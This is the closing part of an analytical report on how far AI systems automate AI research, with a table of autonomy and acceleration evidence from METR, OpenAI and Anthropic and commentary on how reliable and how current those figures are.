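| Shadow evaluations | Autonomy in open-ended research | Kirgis and colleagues | Authors rejected both papers | Yes |
| Help with 4–8 hour tasks | Autonomy in daily research | OpenAI, with an AI classifier | People intervened in over half of successes | Yes |
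| Reliable task length | Autonomy in daily research | Naam, from OpenAI's data | About 15 minutes at 80% success | Yes |
| Time horizon | Autonomy on well-defined tasks | METR | At least 16 hours at 50% success | No |
| Training-code test | Skill at a scored task | Anthropic | 52 times as fast | No |
| Staff surveys | Perceived acceleration | Anthropic | 4 to 12 times | Too weak to tell |
| Capability scores | Acceleration | METR, from Anthropic's data | 1.9 times as fast | No |

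A "low" rating is still right for full autonomy. No developer has shown an AI system choosing its own research questions, pursuing them for weeks without help and deciding to train a successor. Astra's High rating doesn't change this, because OpenAI's High level describes a very good assistant. But "low" is wrong for the share of work that AI does, and probably wrong for acceleration at Anthropic, where AI may have sped up progress a lot while people were still directing it.

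The companies supplied every figure on the share of work, and they have commercial reasons to want that share to look large. They have less reason to exaggerate how often their agents need help, so OpenAI's figure on interventions is more persuasive than its count of agent-workdays. The shadow evaluations are the only result in the table for which outsiders both ran the research test and controlled the grading, but these evaluations cover just two papers.

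The evidence for low autonomy also goes out of date quickly. OpenAI's task data ended in July, before the company released GPT-6 Astra, and Kirgis and colleagues used models that both developers have since replaced. METR found no significant bottleneck to further progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study. Repeating the shadow evaluations with the models of November 2026, and giving human researchers the same six days, would do more to settle the question than another staff survey.
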